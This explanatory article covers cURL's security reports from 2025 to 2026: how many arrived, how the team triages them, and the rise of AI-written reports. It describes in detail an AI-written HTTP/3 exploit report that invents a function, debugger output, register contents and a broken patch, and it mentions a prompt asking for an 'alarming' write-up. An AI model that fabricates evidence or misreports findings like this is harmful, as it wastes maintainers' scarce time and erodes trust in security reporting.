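# Security reports to cURL, 2025–2026: how many arrived, and how AI-written reports went from invented to mostly accurate

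## What is curl, and what happens to a security report sent to it?

curl (also written cURL) is a free, open source program for transferring data to and from servers on the internet. Someone types the command followed by a web address, and curl fetches whatever is there or uploads a file to it. The same project makes libcurl, a library: code that other programmers build into their own software so that they don't have to write the networking part themselves. In 2025 and 2026 curl's maintainers received a growing stream of security reports, in which people claim to have found a flaw that an attacker could use, and AI tools had a hand in more and more of them. At first most of the AI-written reports were worthless. By late 2026 most were accurate.

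curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl*, dates its origin to November 1996. A Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, had posted a bare-bones download tool of a little over a hundred lines. Stenberg, who lives in Sweden and wanted daily currency rates for a chat-room bot, began sending in patches and soon took the tool over. It became curl in March 1998, and libcurl followed in August 2000. The code now runs to about 185,000 lines of C, an old language that leaves the handling of memory to the programmer and so makes some classic security mistakes easy to commit.

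Stenberg estimates that libcurl has thirty billion installations. The estimate is rough, as he says, because the project looks for mentions of curl in credit screens, licence lists and manuals, and one very popular app adding or dropping the library could change the total by several billion. The library is used in phones, servers, operating systems, cars, televisions, printers, fridges and medical devices. NASA has confirmed that curl helped with a Mars landing mission.

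Some of the machines these devices contact through curl belong to people with bad intentions. In October 2026, for example, the project fixed a mistake in how libcurl uploads files over HTTP/2, a newer version of the protocol that carries web pages. A malicious server could interrupt an upload at a chosen moment and cause libcurl to keep using memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, under the right conditions, run its own code on the victim's machine. Stenberg thinks this attack is extremely hard to carry out, because the upload has to be about the right size and the attacker has to predict the layout of the victim's memory. The more likely result is a crash.

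Fixes also take time to reach users. In a September 2025 interview with Help Net Security, *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*, Stenberg explained that the project, with some exceptions, ships only source code and leaves operating system makers and others to build and distribute the finished program. A television therefore gets a fix only if and when its manufacturer distributes it.

curl is not a company and belongs to none. Stenberg worked on it in his spare time for more than twenty years. Since 2 February 2019 wolfSSL, a firm that sells commercial support for curl, has employed him to work on it full time, as he recalled on his blog in daniel.haxx.se's *Five year full time curl anniversary* (2024). Thousands of people have contributed code, but he keeps the final say.

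Security reports go to a much smaller group, the curl security team, whose seven members are all long-time maintainers: Stenberg, Max Dymond, Stefan Eissing, Dan Fandrich, James Fuller, Daniel Gustafsson and Viktor Szakats. Stenberg named these seven on his blog in October 2024, and Stenberg (2026), a slide deck on curl's security, lists the same seven, so the team stayed the same size while its workload grew.

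### HackerOne and the bug bounty

In 2025 the team received its reports through HackerOne, a commercial platform where outsiders can privately tell an organisation about flaws in its software. Each report opens a private conversation between the reporter and the team, which lasts until the team closes it with a verdict. Many organisations on HackerOne also run a bug bounty, which Fortune (2017) described as a reward, typically cash, for disclosing a flaw to the people who can patch it before a malicious hacker finds it. HackerOne began offering its bounty service free to open source projects in March 2017.

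curl opened its bounty there in April 2019. Stenberg gave the reasoning in daniel.haxx.se's *curl + hackerone = TRUE* (2019): security researchers have limited time, curl competes for it with every other project, and a search for flaws can eat up so much of it that people give up before they find anything. Money might keep them going. The first rewards went up to 500 dollars for the mildest flaws and 2,000 for the worst.

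From 2021, the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open source and core internet software, set the rewards for finding security flaws in curl. It paid 80% of the money to finders and gave curl the other 20% towards fixing the flaws, according to HackerOne. By 2024, the reward was about 500 dollars for a mild flaw and almost 5,000 for a serious one. The top award was 10,000 dollars for a critical flaw, according to LWN, a news site for Linux and open source, but nobody had found one by October 2024.

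The bounties mostly paid for skilled work. In *curl bug-bounty stats* (daniel.haxx.se, 2024), Stenberg described how the good finders worked. Some wrote their own fuzzers, programs that feed software masses of malformed input to make it fail, and used them on code that the project's own fuzzers had tested less thoroughly. Others started from an old flaw and looked for the same pattern elsewhere, or for gaps in the fix. The best ones knew both the protocols and the source code, and looked for places where the two did not match. In five and a half years, 27 people collected 84,260 dollars for 69 vulnerabilities, 25 of which came from Harry Sintonen. That is less than 1,300 dollars a month for about one vulnerability a month, in software that runs almost everywhere. Stenberg called the programme an "undisputed success", and those figures support him.

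In the same post, Stenberg described a weakness of the bounty. It paid only for confirmed vulnerabilities, but it tempted anyone who thought they might get lucky. Some people ran scanners over curl's website and demanded money for "exposed" information that the project publishes anyway. These reports took the team a few minutes to handle. A long, plausible-looking report about a flaw that didn't exist could take far longer, because somebody had to follow the whole argument before rejecting it. Stenberg already mentioned AI as one possible source of such reports. They had presumably been fairly rare because a convincing one took a lot of work to write. A text generator removes most of that work, while the reward stays the same. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

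### The path of a report in 2025

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the procedure as of September 2025, when the team still handled every report in private. The reporter files a description on HackerOne that only the reporter and the security team can read. Someone on the team replies, on average within the first hour. As of October 2024, the team had never missed its goal of replying within a day. Since October 2026, it has asked people to submit reports of less severe problems in public.

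The team then triages the report, which means judging what kind of report it is. Team members read up on the protocol and the code, try the reporter's test scripts on different builds, and ask the reporter questions. This takes from hours to several days. For reports that turned out to describe a security problem, Stenberg said in 2024 that the "medium" time to reach that conclusion was 36 hours. He probably meant the median. According to a July 2025 post on daniel.haxx.se, each report occupies three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each.

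The team closes most reports at that point. If a report describes an ordinary bug, the discussion moves to the public bug tracker. The few that describe a real vulnerability go on to a longer stage, in which the team and the reporter work out exactly what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, and try to agree on how serious it is. Reporters usually rate their finding several degrees more serious than the team does, and the team occasionally overrules them. The discussion also produces a first patch, partly to check that everyone has understood the problem.

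For milder flaws, the team proposes the fix in the public repository like any other change, without mentioning security, so that it gets weeks of testing before the release. For serious flaws, the team holds the fix back until about 48 hours before the release. It can't wait longer because all of curl's testing infrastructure works on public code.

Meanwhile someone writes the advisory, a public document that explains the mistake, names the affected versions and credits the finder. As part of this, they search the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw. Stenberg told Help Net Security that the average vulnerability had been in the code for about eight years when somebody reported it. The flaw also gets a CVE, a public identifier for the vulnerability, and curl has the authority to assign its own CVEs. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open source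 operating systems. On release day it publishes the advisory, the CVE and the fixed version together. curl makes a release every eight weeks, so the wait is never longer than that. Once the advisory is published, the finder can claim the bounty.

The team also publishes the original report and the whole discussion under it, and does the same for rejected reports. This lets outsiders check Stenberg's account of what the project receives against the reports themselves.

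One flaw reported in the summer of 2025 went through this process in thirty days. On 11 August Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to find vulnerabilities, reported a mistake in how libcurl handles cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store with their visitors. A site can mark a cookie as secure, and an unencrypted site with the same name must then not overwrite it. The mistake made libcurl read past the end of a piece of memory while comparing two cookies. Depending on what that memory contained, libcurl could crash or let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie. The team warned the operating system makers on 5 September and published the fix on 10 September as CVE-2025-9086. The reward was 505 dollars.

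Two of curl's records of this flaw give starting dates almost twelve years apart. The advisory, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), traces the mistake to version 7.31.0, released in 2013. The machine-readable record, *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), last modified in May 2026, traces it to version 8.13.0, released in April 2025. The later date is probably a correction.

### Verdicts and severity

A vulnerability is confirmed when the security team agrees that an attacker could use it to harm curl's users. Once the team has fixed it, the report's status becomes what HackerOne's *Report States* calls "resolved", and the reporter gains seven reputation points on the platform.

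The most confusing verdict is "just a bug", the team's phrase for a report of a real defect with no security consequence. HackerOne's nearest equivalent is "informative", which leaves the reporter's reputation unchanged. curl's disclosure policy lists many problems that normally get this verdict or a lower one. If a malicious server can make curl crash but do nothing worse, the team will probably not call that a vulnerability, because such a server can already cause as much trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. Small memory leaks don't count either, nor do failures that appear only when an application uses libcurl in ways the documentation rules out.

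"Not applicable" means that the report contains no valid, reproducible problem, and the reporter loses five points. A duplicate describes something the team already knew about, usually from an earlier report. "AI slop" is Stenberg's own term for AI-written reports whose claims are invented or worthless, and HackerOne has no equivalent state. He has said explicitly that an accurate report is not slop, even if an AI wrote it and it is much too long.

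Confirmed vulnerabilities get one of four grades:

- LOW: truly hard or unlikely to exploit. curl's *CVE-2025-0725* (2025) describes a typical case, a memory error that occurs only if curl runs together with a version of the compression library zlib that its makers replaced in August 2003.
- MEDIUM: easier to trigger, or in more widely used features, though something else usually has to go wrong as well before it becomes serious.
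- HIGH: a serious problem in itself, and not hard to exploit.
- CRITICAL: an attacker anywhere on the network can easily take over a system with a common configuration, without logging in and without any action by the user.

The top two grades are rare. In September 2025 Stenberg counted two among about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities from the previous five years or so.

These grades don't match the ones in most vulnerability databases, which use CVSS, a formula that scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its features. curl's team considers CVSS broken and refuses to use it, although curl's bounty rules still named it as the basis for grading in January 2026, apparently a leftover. Other organisations calculate CVSS scores for curl's flaws anyway, so any count of serious flaws depends heavily on which scale it uses. For example, curl graded the cookie flaw LOW, but OSV's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025),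 an entry in a public database of open source vulnerabilities, lists it as 7.5, or "High".

### The first six years of the bounty

In April 2025 Stenberg, who posts on the social network Mastodon as bagder, gave the totals for the bounty's first six years. They serve as a baseline, along with the totals he had published six months earlier.

| Verdict | To October 2024 | To April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
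| Confirmed vulnerability | 73 (15%) | 78 (15%) |
| Just a bug | 92 (19%) | 104 (20%) |
| AI slop | no separate count | 11 (2%) |
| Not applicable, other kinds | 311 (65%) | 327 (63%) |
| Still open | 1 | 0 |
| All reports | 477 | 520 |

The confirmed rate, the share of reports that the team accepts as vulnerabilities, was 15% at both dates. According to LWN, Stenberg recalled a similar rate, one in six, from the time before AI-written reports. A little over a third of all reports identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Over the six years, the team received about seven reports a month and confirmed about one of them as a vulnerability. By September 2025, the pace had doubled to three or four reports a week.

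Stenberg gave no figure for duplicates, so they must be counted in the other categories, most likely under not applicable. The 2% for AI slop is an average over a period that began in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT made it easy for anyone to generate a plausible report. Nearly all of the eleven slop reports must have come in the second half of the period, so by April 2025 slop already made up more than 2% of incoming reports.

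## How many reports arrived, and did the April 2026 projection hold?

The bounty's first 520 reports took six years to arrive. In 2025 alone, curl received 181 security reports, and at the pace seen by April 2026, it would receive about 325 that year. Neither the project nor Stenberg seems to have published a 2026 total since then, but the many partial figures in his posts and weekly emails suggest that reports came in somewhat faster after April than before, excluding July, when curl accepted none.

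### The April figures and what they count

The numbers come from an article that Bloomberg published on 17 April 2026 after talking to Stenberg. Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026) gives 181 reports for 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined. The next day, Zorro (2026) quoted the article's following paragraph in a forum post under the same title. That paragraph gives 87 reports by 9 April and a pace of "some 325" for 2026, roughly as many as curl received from 2020 through 2023. A forum post is a weak source for a number that people repeat so often, though the 87 roughly matches what Stenberg himself wrote that week.

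Bloomberg described the 181 as notifications of "bugs or vulnerabilities", which is too broad. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email, *Daniel's week*, on 13 March that each of the two previous curl releases had fixed around 400 bugs, so a count of everything people reported to the project in a year would have to be far larger than 181. Stenberg tracks the number of security reports. In December 2025, for example, he posted a graph on Mastodon of curl's HackerOne reports per year, with 2025 far above any earlier year and some weeks still to go (Stenberg, 2025).

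Stenberg's counts support Bloomberg's comparisons with earlier years. As bagder, he had counted 439 reports by April 2024, five years into the bounty, an average of 88 a year. A year later he counted 520, an increase of 81. At those rates, two years would bring 160 to 175 reports, slightly fewer than the 181 in 2025, and four years at the older average would bring about 350. HackerOne's own data show the same jump. In a comparison it made for curl, which Stenberg reported in January 2026, the project's report volume rose sharply over four quarters.

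### From 87 reports to 325

A rate of 181 reports a year averages one every 48 hours. In 2026, 87 reports arrived in the 99 days through 9 April, an average of one every 27 hours. At that pace, a full year would bring 321. Bloomberg's 325 is slightly higher, probably because of rounding or because it leaves out the unfinished last day.

Even at a steady pace, a projection from 87 reports would be rough. When events arrive independently at a constant rate, the typical random error in a count is about its square root, which here is nine. Scaled up to a year, that is 34 reports in either direction. The real uncertainty is larger because security reports don't arrive independently. One person with a new tool can send a dozen in an afternoon.

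The bigger problem is that the pace was changing. A straight-line projection extends the average so far to December. When a rate rises steadily, its average over a period equals the rate at the middle of that period, so an average taken on 9 April matches the rate on 19 February and is already out of date. February was also unusually quiet. curl had just stopped paying for reports and had moved its intake from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 February that the frequency had gone down, but thought it was too early to draw conclusions. Later that month he wrote that the inflow had "dried out substantially". The project went back to HackerOne on 1 March.

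Stenberg wrote on 18 April that reports were arriving every 20 hours on average, a rate that would bring 438 in a year. If the rate instead kept rising as fast as it had between mid-February and mid-April, the year's total would be about 590, which is 365 times the projected daily rate on 2 July, the middle of the year. The data available in mid-April could therefore support projections from 321 to 590, depending on whether one extended the average to date, the latest rate or the trend. Bloomberg extended the average, which gave the lowest total. Stenberg expected the pace to increase but gave no figure.

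Bloomberg's count is slightly lower than Stenberg's description implies. Stenberg (2026), writing on 11 April, put the rate for 2026 so far at "a little over double" that of 2025. Double the 2025 rate would have produced 98 reports by 9 April, but Bloomberg counted 87, which is about 1.8 times the 2025 rate. Stenberg may have had the most recent weeks in mind, or the 87 may cover only HackerOne and leave out reports submitted on GitHub in February, which could plausibly number a dozen. Bloomberg's wording does not make clear which explanation is right.

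### The rise had begun in 2025

Stenberg's other statements allow a check on the 181, and they also show how lopsided that year was.

The bounty still received about seven reports a month in early 2025, its old pace, so fewer than thirty arrived in the first four months. In July Stenberg gave the rate as about two a week. By September three to four were arriving each week, and Stenberg put the bounty's total at almost 600. The total had been 520 in late April, so about four a week had arrived since then, and the July figure was probably an average for the year to date. That puts the 2025 count near 110 by September. For the year to end at 181, the remaining months had to bring about 70, or four to six a week.

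The weekly emails from that autumn are consistent with this, though the counts vary a lot from week to week. Stenberg (2025) reported only two submissions in one October week. There were six in the week to his email of 13 December 2025 and nine in the week to his email of 27 December, which included Christmas.

The 87 reports of early 2026 come to 6.2 a week. That pace looked alarming in April, but cURL had apparently already reached it in those December weeks. The yearly average of one report every 48 hours hides this because it combines a quiet spring with a busy December. Two weeks are thin evidence, but they suggest that the number of reports rose in two steps, first during the second half of 2025 and again from March 2026, with the February lull in between.

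### April to July 2026

Stenberg (2026) counted ten new reports in one week in early April, and seven more arrived the next week. Around 22 April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described the recent rate as about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double the rate of previous years.

On Thursday 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours while Stenberg was mostly away from his keyboard. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 18 May that this would have been two months' worth two years earlier. Based on the bounty totals, it would have been closer to three months' worth. Because of days like this, an average rate is a poor guide to the team's workload in any given week.

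In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) wrote on 26 May that reports were arriving at four to five times the rate of 2024 and double the rate of 2025, or more than one a day. These rough multiples are broadly consistent with the other counts. Double the 181 reports of 2025 is 362 a year, just under one a day. Dividing 362 by four and by five gives between 72 and 91 reports for 2024, and the bounty totals show 81 between April 2024 and April 2025.

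The rate of new reports had also stopped rising. It was one every 20 hours, or 1.2 a day, in mid-April and a little over one a day in late May. Stenberg's email of 5 June also gave an average of more than one a day over recent months. By then, the total could reach 590, the figure for a continuing upward trend, only if the rate rose again, while 321 looked too low. Stenberg attributed a slower week later in June to chance, and on 26 June he wrote that new reports were arriving again after that week's release (Stenberg, 2026). At these rates, curl would have received about 170 to 185 reports by the end of June, roughly as many as in all of 2025.

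The July count is zero because Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 9 a.m. on 3 August. Someone sent one to his private address anyway, and he ignored it.

### August to December 2026

The break offers a rough test of where the reports were coming from. If researchers had kept searching at the June pace and saved up their findings, between thirty and forty reports should have been waiting on 3 August. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) warned that day of a possible rush with many duplicates. The first report came within half an hour, but no rush followed. In his August emails, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in the first week and on 14 August called the frequency "rather low".

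Why it stayed low is unclear. Some of the people who would have reported in July may have lost interest or moved on to other software. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects and saw no real slowdown there in July, so interest in security flaws had not faded in general. The lull had ended by 5 September, when Stenberg (2026) described an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search source code for flaws. Part of that queue had built up because the team had stopped assessing reports for a few days before a release.

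He gave no counts for the next six weeks, but wrote in an email on 16 October that the wave was clearly not over. On Saturday 17 October he began catching up on the backlog. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 24 October that about ten new reports had arrived per day over that weekend and the following days. At the 2024 rate, ten reports would have taken about six weeks to arrive.

Because of that spell, from 26 October the project asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM problems publicly on GitHub and to use HackerOne only for the rest. By 14 November, more than 50 reports had come in on GitHub, according to an email Stenberg (2026) sent that day. He dated the switch to 20 October, when it was announced, rather than 26 October, so the period was 19 to 25 days and the rate 14 to 18 reports a week.

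At the end of October, the maintainer Max Dymond signed curl up for OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses to search important open source projects for vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the first automated email from the scanner came on 5 November. Its first delivery was a single archive file with 45 findings, which Stenberg imported into GitHub partly with scripts and partly by hand.

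The "more than 50" may include those 45, but Stenberg more likely counted the two separately, which would mean the project had close to a hundred new items to assess in under four weeks. In his email of the following week, written on 21 November, Stenberg (2026) described eight new reports as a return to "a somewhat more sensible rate". If the "more than 50" had included the 45, other people would have submitted only a handful of reports in about three weeks, and eight in a week would have been an increase.

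On 5 December another batch arrived from the scanner, with 25 findings. The team put off looking at them until after the release planned for the following Wednesday.

### Why the count became harder

Stenberg (2026) wrote in that day's email that the project was still getting many vulnerability reports, but that they had become harder to count because people now mostly submitted them on GitHub instead of HackerOne.

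Security reports are easy to count on HackerOne, because everything submitted to curl's programme there is a security report by definition and has its own record, whatever the verdict. On GitHub, they go into the public issue tracker alongside ordinary bugs and questions. Stenberg observed that the first people to use the new route did not particularly mention security in their titles, so a maintainer has to read each new issue, notice that it might describe a vulnerability, and label it by hand. Once the team has assessed the issue, it replaces this label with another for the verdict. A count of labelled issues would be complete only if the maintainers had spotted every report, and Stenberg asked readers to speak up if the team missed any.

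The change also means the old series can't be used to compare the end of 2026 with anything earlier. Stenberg estimates that the team could quickly place over 90% of the submissions of recent years below HIGH severity. Reports like those now belong on GitHub, so a HackerOne graph would show a steep drop in November even if people were reporting as much as ever. The series also has gaps in February, when intake was on GitHub, and in July, when intake was closed.

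When a reporter sends a minor problem to HackerOne, the team closes it there and asks the reporter to file it again on GitHub, so adding the two platforms' totals may count some reports twice.

Batched findings also make the reports harder to count. In June, before any of these rule changes, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and delivered a list of 22 issues (Stenberg, 12 June 2026). That list could count as one report or 22, and the scanner's two batches as two reports or 70. The number of findings matters more for the team's workload, since someone has to assess each one, but the 181 reports of 2025 were separate submissions. A comparison of the two years has to count both the same way.

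The rise in security reports also spread to other contributions during the autumn. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, written for a talk on 6 October, Stenberg (2026) noted that curl had not seen the rise in its regular issues or in pull requests, which are changes to the code that outsiders propose. This made sense as long as people wanted credit for finding a vulnerability. Less than three weeks later, he reported that pull requests made at least partly with AI had risen steeply over roughly the past month, so the increase must have been starting around the time of the talk. The project responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

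By 21 November ordinary bug reports were growing too. People were using AI tools to find problems, as others had for vulnerability reports, but they no longer claimed that the problems affected security. Some of these findings would probably have arrived as security reports a few months earlier. The total number of GitHub issues doesn't show how much ordinary bug reports grew, because the new policy moved most security reports into the same tracker at the end of October. A fall in security reports after that date could mean that people were finding fewer problems, or that they were describing fewer of them as security problems.

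### An estimate for 2026

curl's *Project status dashboard* has a graph of HackerOne reports but no printed total. Stenberg's October slides have a graph of the hours between reports, updated to September, also without numbers. The table therefore adds up the partial figures for separate submissions, leaving out the three batches.

| Period in 2026 | Basis | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 9 April | Bloomberg's count | 87 | 87 |
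| 10 April to 30 June | from one a day to one every 20 hours | 82 | 98 |
| 1 July to 2 August | intake closed | 0 | 0 |
| 3 August to 16 October | from five a week to one every 20 hours | 54 | 90 |
| 17 to 25 October | ten a day, for four to seven days | 40 | 70 |
| 26 October to 13 November | more than 50 on GitHub, with or without the batch of 45 | 6 | 55 |
| 14 November to 5 December | eight in the first week, then eight to eighteen a week | 24 | 45 |
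| Total | | 293 | 445 |

The August to October row is the least certain because its only weekly count is the seven reports of the first week. The lower figure of five a week is a guess that allows for the quiet middle of August, and the upper figure uses April's rate. The low figure for early November assumes that the batch of 45 was part of the "more than 50", which is unlikely. The high total may count twice some October reports that people resubmitted on GitHub. A total somewhat above the middle of the range, perhaps 370 to 400, seems most plausible. If each finding in the three batches counts as a report, the range rises by 92, to between 385 and 537.

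In a post from before mid-October 2026, Stenberg wrote that the project had handled "way over one thousand" vulnerability reports over the years. The bounty totals and the 181 reports for 2025 put the count since the bounty opened in April 2019 at about 670 by the end of 2025, and the table's figures up to 16 October 2026 raise it to between 895 and 950. There must also have been a good number of reports before the bounty, since curl was already twenty-one years old when it opened. Stenberg's remark is therefore compatible with the estimate but can't narrow it down.

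The April projection was fairly accurate, though partly by luck. At eight reports a week, the rest of December would add about thirty, bringing the full-year total to roughly 325 to 475 separate submissions. Bloomberg's 325 is at the bottom of that range. But nobody could have known in April that curl would accept no reports for 33 days. Excluding those days, the pace of early 2026 would have produced only about 270 reports by 5 December, which is below even the low estimate. A rate of one report every 20 hours, with the same adjustment, gives about 365 by that date, close to the middle of the estimates.

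## What was wrong with the AI-written reports of 2025?

In 2025, curl received 181 security reports, more than twice the 86 it received in 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 2 January (Stenberg, 2026). The extra reports revealed hardly any extra vulnerabilities. Some described real bugs that posed no danger, some came from people who had misunderstood what curl is supposed to do, and a fair number were made up by an AI. One report from May 2025 became Stenberg's standard example of this AI slop.

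### A report in which nothing was real

On 4 May 2025 a HackerOne user sent curl a report describing an attack on its support for HTTP/3, the successor to HTTP/2. In the report, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a malicious server tells curl that two streams of data depend on each other. This supposedly makes curl corrupt its own memory and then crash, or even run the attacker's code. The report rated the risk as high and had numbered chapters, code for the malicious server, a script to start the attack, an analysis of the crash and a rule for detecting such attacks on a network.

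Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, the slides for a talk at the FOSDEM conference, listed four lies in it.

The crash supposedly happened in a function called ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame, which does not exist in curl or the libraries it uses. The name is plausible because ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3.

The second lie is a session in gdb, a debugger that lets a programmer pause a running program and look inside. The commands are real, but the output is invented. It shows curl failing at a precise memory address inside the function that doesn't exist. The report also labels it "Expected Output", which would be an odd label for output the reporter had actually seen.

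The crash itself never happens. A program can't crash inside a function it doesn't have.

Finally, the write-up gives made-up contents for a register, one of the small storage slots inside the processor. Register r15 supposedly held the value 41 eight times in a row. In hexadecimal, 41 is the code for the letter A, and the malicious server's code sends curl tens of thousands of As. A register full of 41s is therefore what one might find if the attacker's data really had been written to the wrong part of memory.

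The attack also required a patch, a set of changes to a Python library called aioquic. *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities* (Purdy, 2025) reports that the patch did not fit the current version of the library. There are some hints why in the patch's text: the header gives a count of nine new lines but only five follow, and the file identifiers, which normally look random, are 1a2b3c4 and d4e5f6a.

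When curl's maintainers asked about the patch, the reporter answered questions nobody had asked, such as what a cyclic dependency is, and explained how to apply a patch with git. The reporter never sent the new patch the maintainers had asked for. Stenberg's slides describe the human in such exchanges as a copy-and-paste proxy, who pastes the maintainers' questions into a chatbot and the answers back into HackerOne.

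### How a language model comes to write this

A language model continues a text so that it resembles its training data. Accounts of real flaws in C programs look much alike, with a function name, some debugger output, a crash and a suspicious register. A model trained on many of them can produce another without ever running curl. If someone asks it for a security flaw, it is likely to describe one, because people seldom publish long accounts of flaws they looked for and didn't find. This is only the general mechanism, and evilginx's prompt is not public, so how much of this text came from a model is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

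The people prompting the AI made things worse. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, LWN's account of the FOSDEM talk (Brockmeier, 2026), Stenberg says that many reporters believe ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask for one. Others wanted drama. Stenberg told Purdy that one reporter accidentally pasted the prompt into the report, and that the prompt ended with "and make it sound alarming".

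What people asked the AI seems to have mattered a lot. After Stenberg publicly complained about the HTTP/3 report, Jim Clover, who runs an IT company, asked ChatGPT o3 to assess it. According to The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025), the response described the report as technically unsound and pointed out that it cited functions that don't exist. This is one case, and the model may have had access to the public discussion, but evilginx could have asked the same question before submitting the report.

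### Why it took an expert to refute

Searching curl's code for the function named in the HTTP/3 report takes seconds, but failing to find it there is not enough to dismiss the report. The function could belong to one of the libraries that curl uses, or to an older or newer version of one.

Harry Sintonen, the bounty's most successful finder, analysed the report that month. He pointed out that when challenged, the reporter evaded by citing other versions of the components, whose identifiers didn't exist either. Because the patch was for code that didn't exist, the team also couldn't run the attack to show that it failed. Sintonen argued that an expert can spot the discrepancies, but that finding them takes time, which experts have little of.

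An earlier case shows how invented reports take up time. On the morning of 28 December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a piece of memory, in curl's code for WebSocket connections. The reporter had a decent reputation on HackerOne, wrote proper English and had included a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow, then asked where it was. The replies contained more invented claims, and he closed the report that afternoon. He couldn't be certain that an AI had written them.

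Other organisations may have been easier to fool. According to The New Stack, a software engineer noticed that evilginx seemed to have earned over 1,900 dollars in bounties from organisations including Adobe and Starbucks. Sintonen suspects that some companies pay because a bounty costs less than an expert's analysis. That would explain the payments, but nobody has shown that the reports behind them were fake. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice told The New Stack that the company had not found widespread evidence of AI hallucinations and that report quality was rising overall. This is only weak evidence against Sintonen's suspicion, since an organisation that pays for an invented flaw presumably doesn't know it was invented.

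### The first complaint and the May 2025 rule

Stenberg first wrote about the problem at length in January 2024, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. He described the WebSocket case and one from the autumn of 2023, in which a user of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, wrongly said that the details of a serious curl flaw had leaked before their publication. The text mixed facts from several older flaws into a new story. The team could close that case quickly because the user had mentioned Bard.

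At that point Stenberg had only two examples of slop among 415 reports, and he expected useful AI tools for finding flaws to appear eventually. He also saw nothing wrong with using AI to translate or polish a report, so signs of AI in the writing were no reason to reject one.

By May 2025, curl had received four obviously AI-generated reports in one week, and Stenberg said the HTTP/3 report had pushed him over the limit. He announced two measures on LinkedIn (Stenberg, 2025). Everyone who submitted a report now had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the submission, and those who said yes would get a series of questions to test whether a thinking human was involved. The team would also immediately ban anyone whose report it judged to be slop. He added that curl had still not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help".

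cURL then issued guidelines on 15 May that told contributors to check that a problem existed and behaved as the AI described, and then to explain it in their own words.

Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports. After that, according to Brockmeier, people stopped admitting it. The rule relied on reporters' honesty but gave careless ones a reason to lie. Bans also did little, because anyone could open a new account the next day.

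### July 2025: AI slop and human slop

The bounty's totals from late April included eleven reports marked as AI slop. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), published in July, listed 21. The team had therefore identified ten more in under three months, nearly as many as in the previous six years. Most of the titles name familiar kinds of bug, such as "Buffer overflow in strcpy" and "Memory Leak".

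In the same post, he estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions so far were AI slop and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. At two reports a week, that means roughly eleven slop reports and three vulnerabilities. The remaining 75% or so were neither.

Some of the remainder were real bugs. Others were what Stenberg called human slop, which was like AI slop except that the team couldn't immediately tell that an AI had made it, though it often suspected so. His FOSDEM slides give examples of bad reports that people could write without AI. Some people reported that curl can read any file on the computer through an address beginning with "file://", which is the intended use of such addresses. Around New Year, many people reported that line breaks in the data given to curl could add extra lines to a request. Only the person using curl can put those line breaks there, so the project added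 an explanation to its disclosure policy.

The slop that the team recognised can't account for most of the fall in quality. Without it, the July figures would show 5 of every 80 reports confirmed as vulnerabilities, or about 6%, still far below the old 15%. So the other reports must have become much worse too.

In December, someone asked Stenberg why reports were increasing even without the likely slop. He guessed that AI had also misled many of the people who sent these other reports, and that they had then written up the result in their own words. He called this "just one theory" and said that slop was very hard to assess. The maintainers see only the finished text, not any AI conversation that may have produced it. They can establish that a function doesn't exist, but they have to judge from the report's style whether an AI or a confused person invented it. The signs are excessive politeness,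 flawless English, headings with capitals on every word, and endless bullet points.

His estimates therefore vary. His July figure of 20% would mean that about 36 of the year's 181 reports were slop. The FOSDEM slides put the share at 30–70%, or between 54 and 127 reports, and note that the exact rate is hard to assess. A real increase during the autumn may explain some of the difference, but the range in the slides is too wide to be more than a rough estimate.

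Stylistic clues were also becoming less useful for spotting bad reports. By 27 December, Stenberg wrote, people almost always used AI for their reports, including some accurate ones. One report that week ran to 736 lines when 20 would have been enough. Around January, posting as bagder, he wrote that the slop was less stupid than before, but that every follow-up question now brought another small essay.

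### From above 15% to below 5%

The share of reports that were confirmed can be measured without guessing which ones AI wrote. In his January 2026 post on the end of the bounty, Stenberg wrote that this share had been somewhere above 15% in previous years and had dropped below 5% from the start of 2025. The totals he published during that time can be used to check these figures.

| Period | New reports | Newly confirmed | Confirmed rate |
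|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to January 2024 | 415 | 64 | 15% |
| January to October 2024 | 62 | 9 | 15% |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 43 | 5 | 12% |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | at least 170 | 9 | about 5% or less |

The last row is partly an estimate. Fewer than thirty of the 181 reports of 2025 had arrived by late April, and twenty more came in the first half of January 2026. The team may also confirm a report in the period after it arrived, so the counts for each period are slightly inexact. The result still supports Stenberg's figure and fits his recollection that the decline began slowly in the second half of 2024. When Stenberg published the April totals, the newest confirmed vulnerability was from a report 90 days old, so the drop was probably already steep by early 2025.

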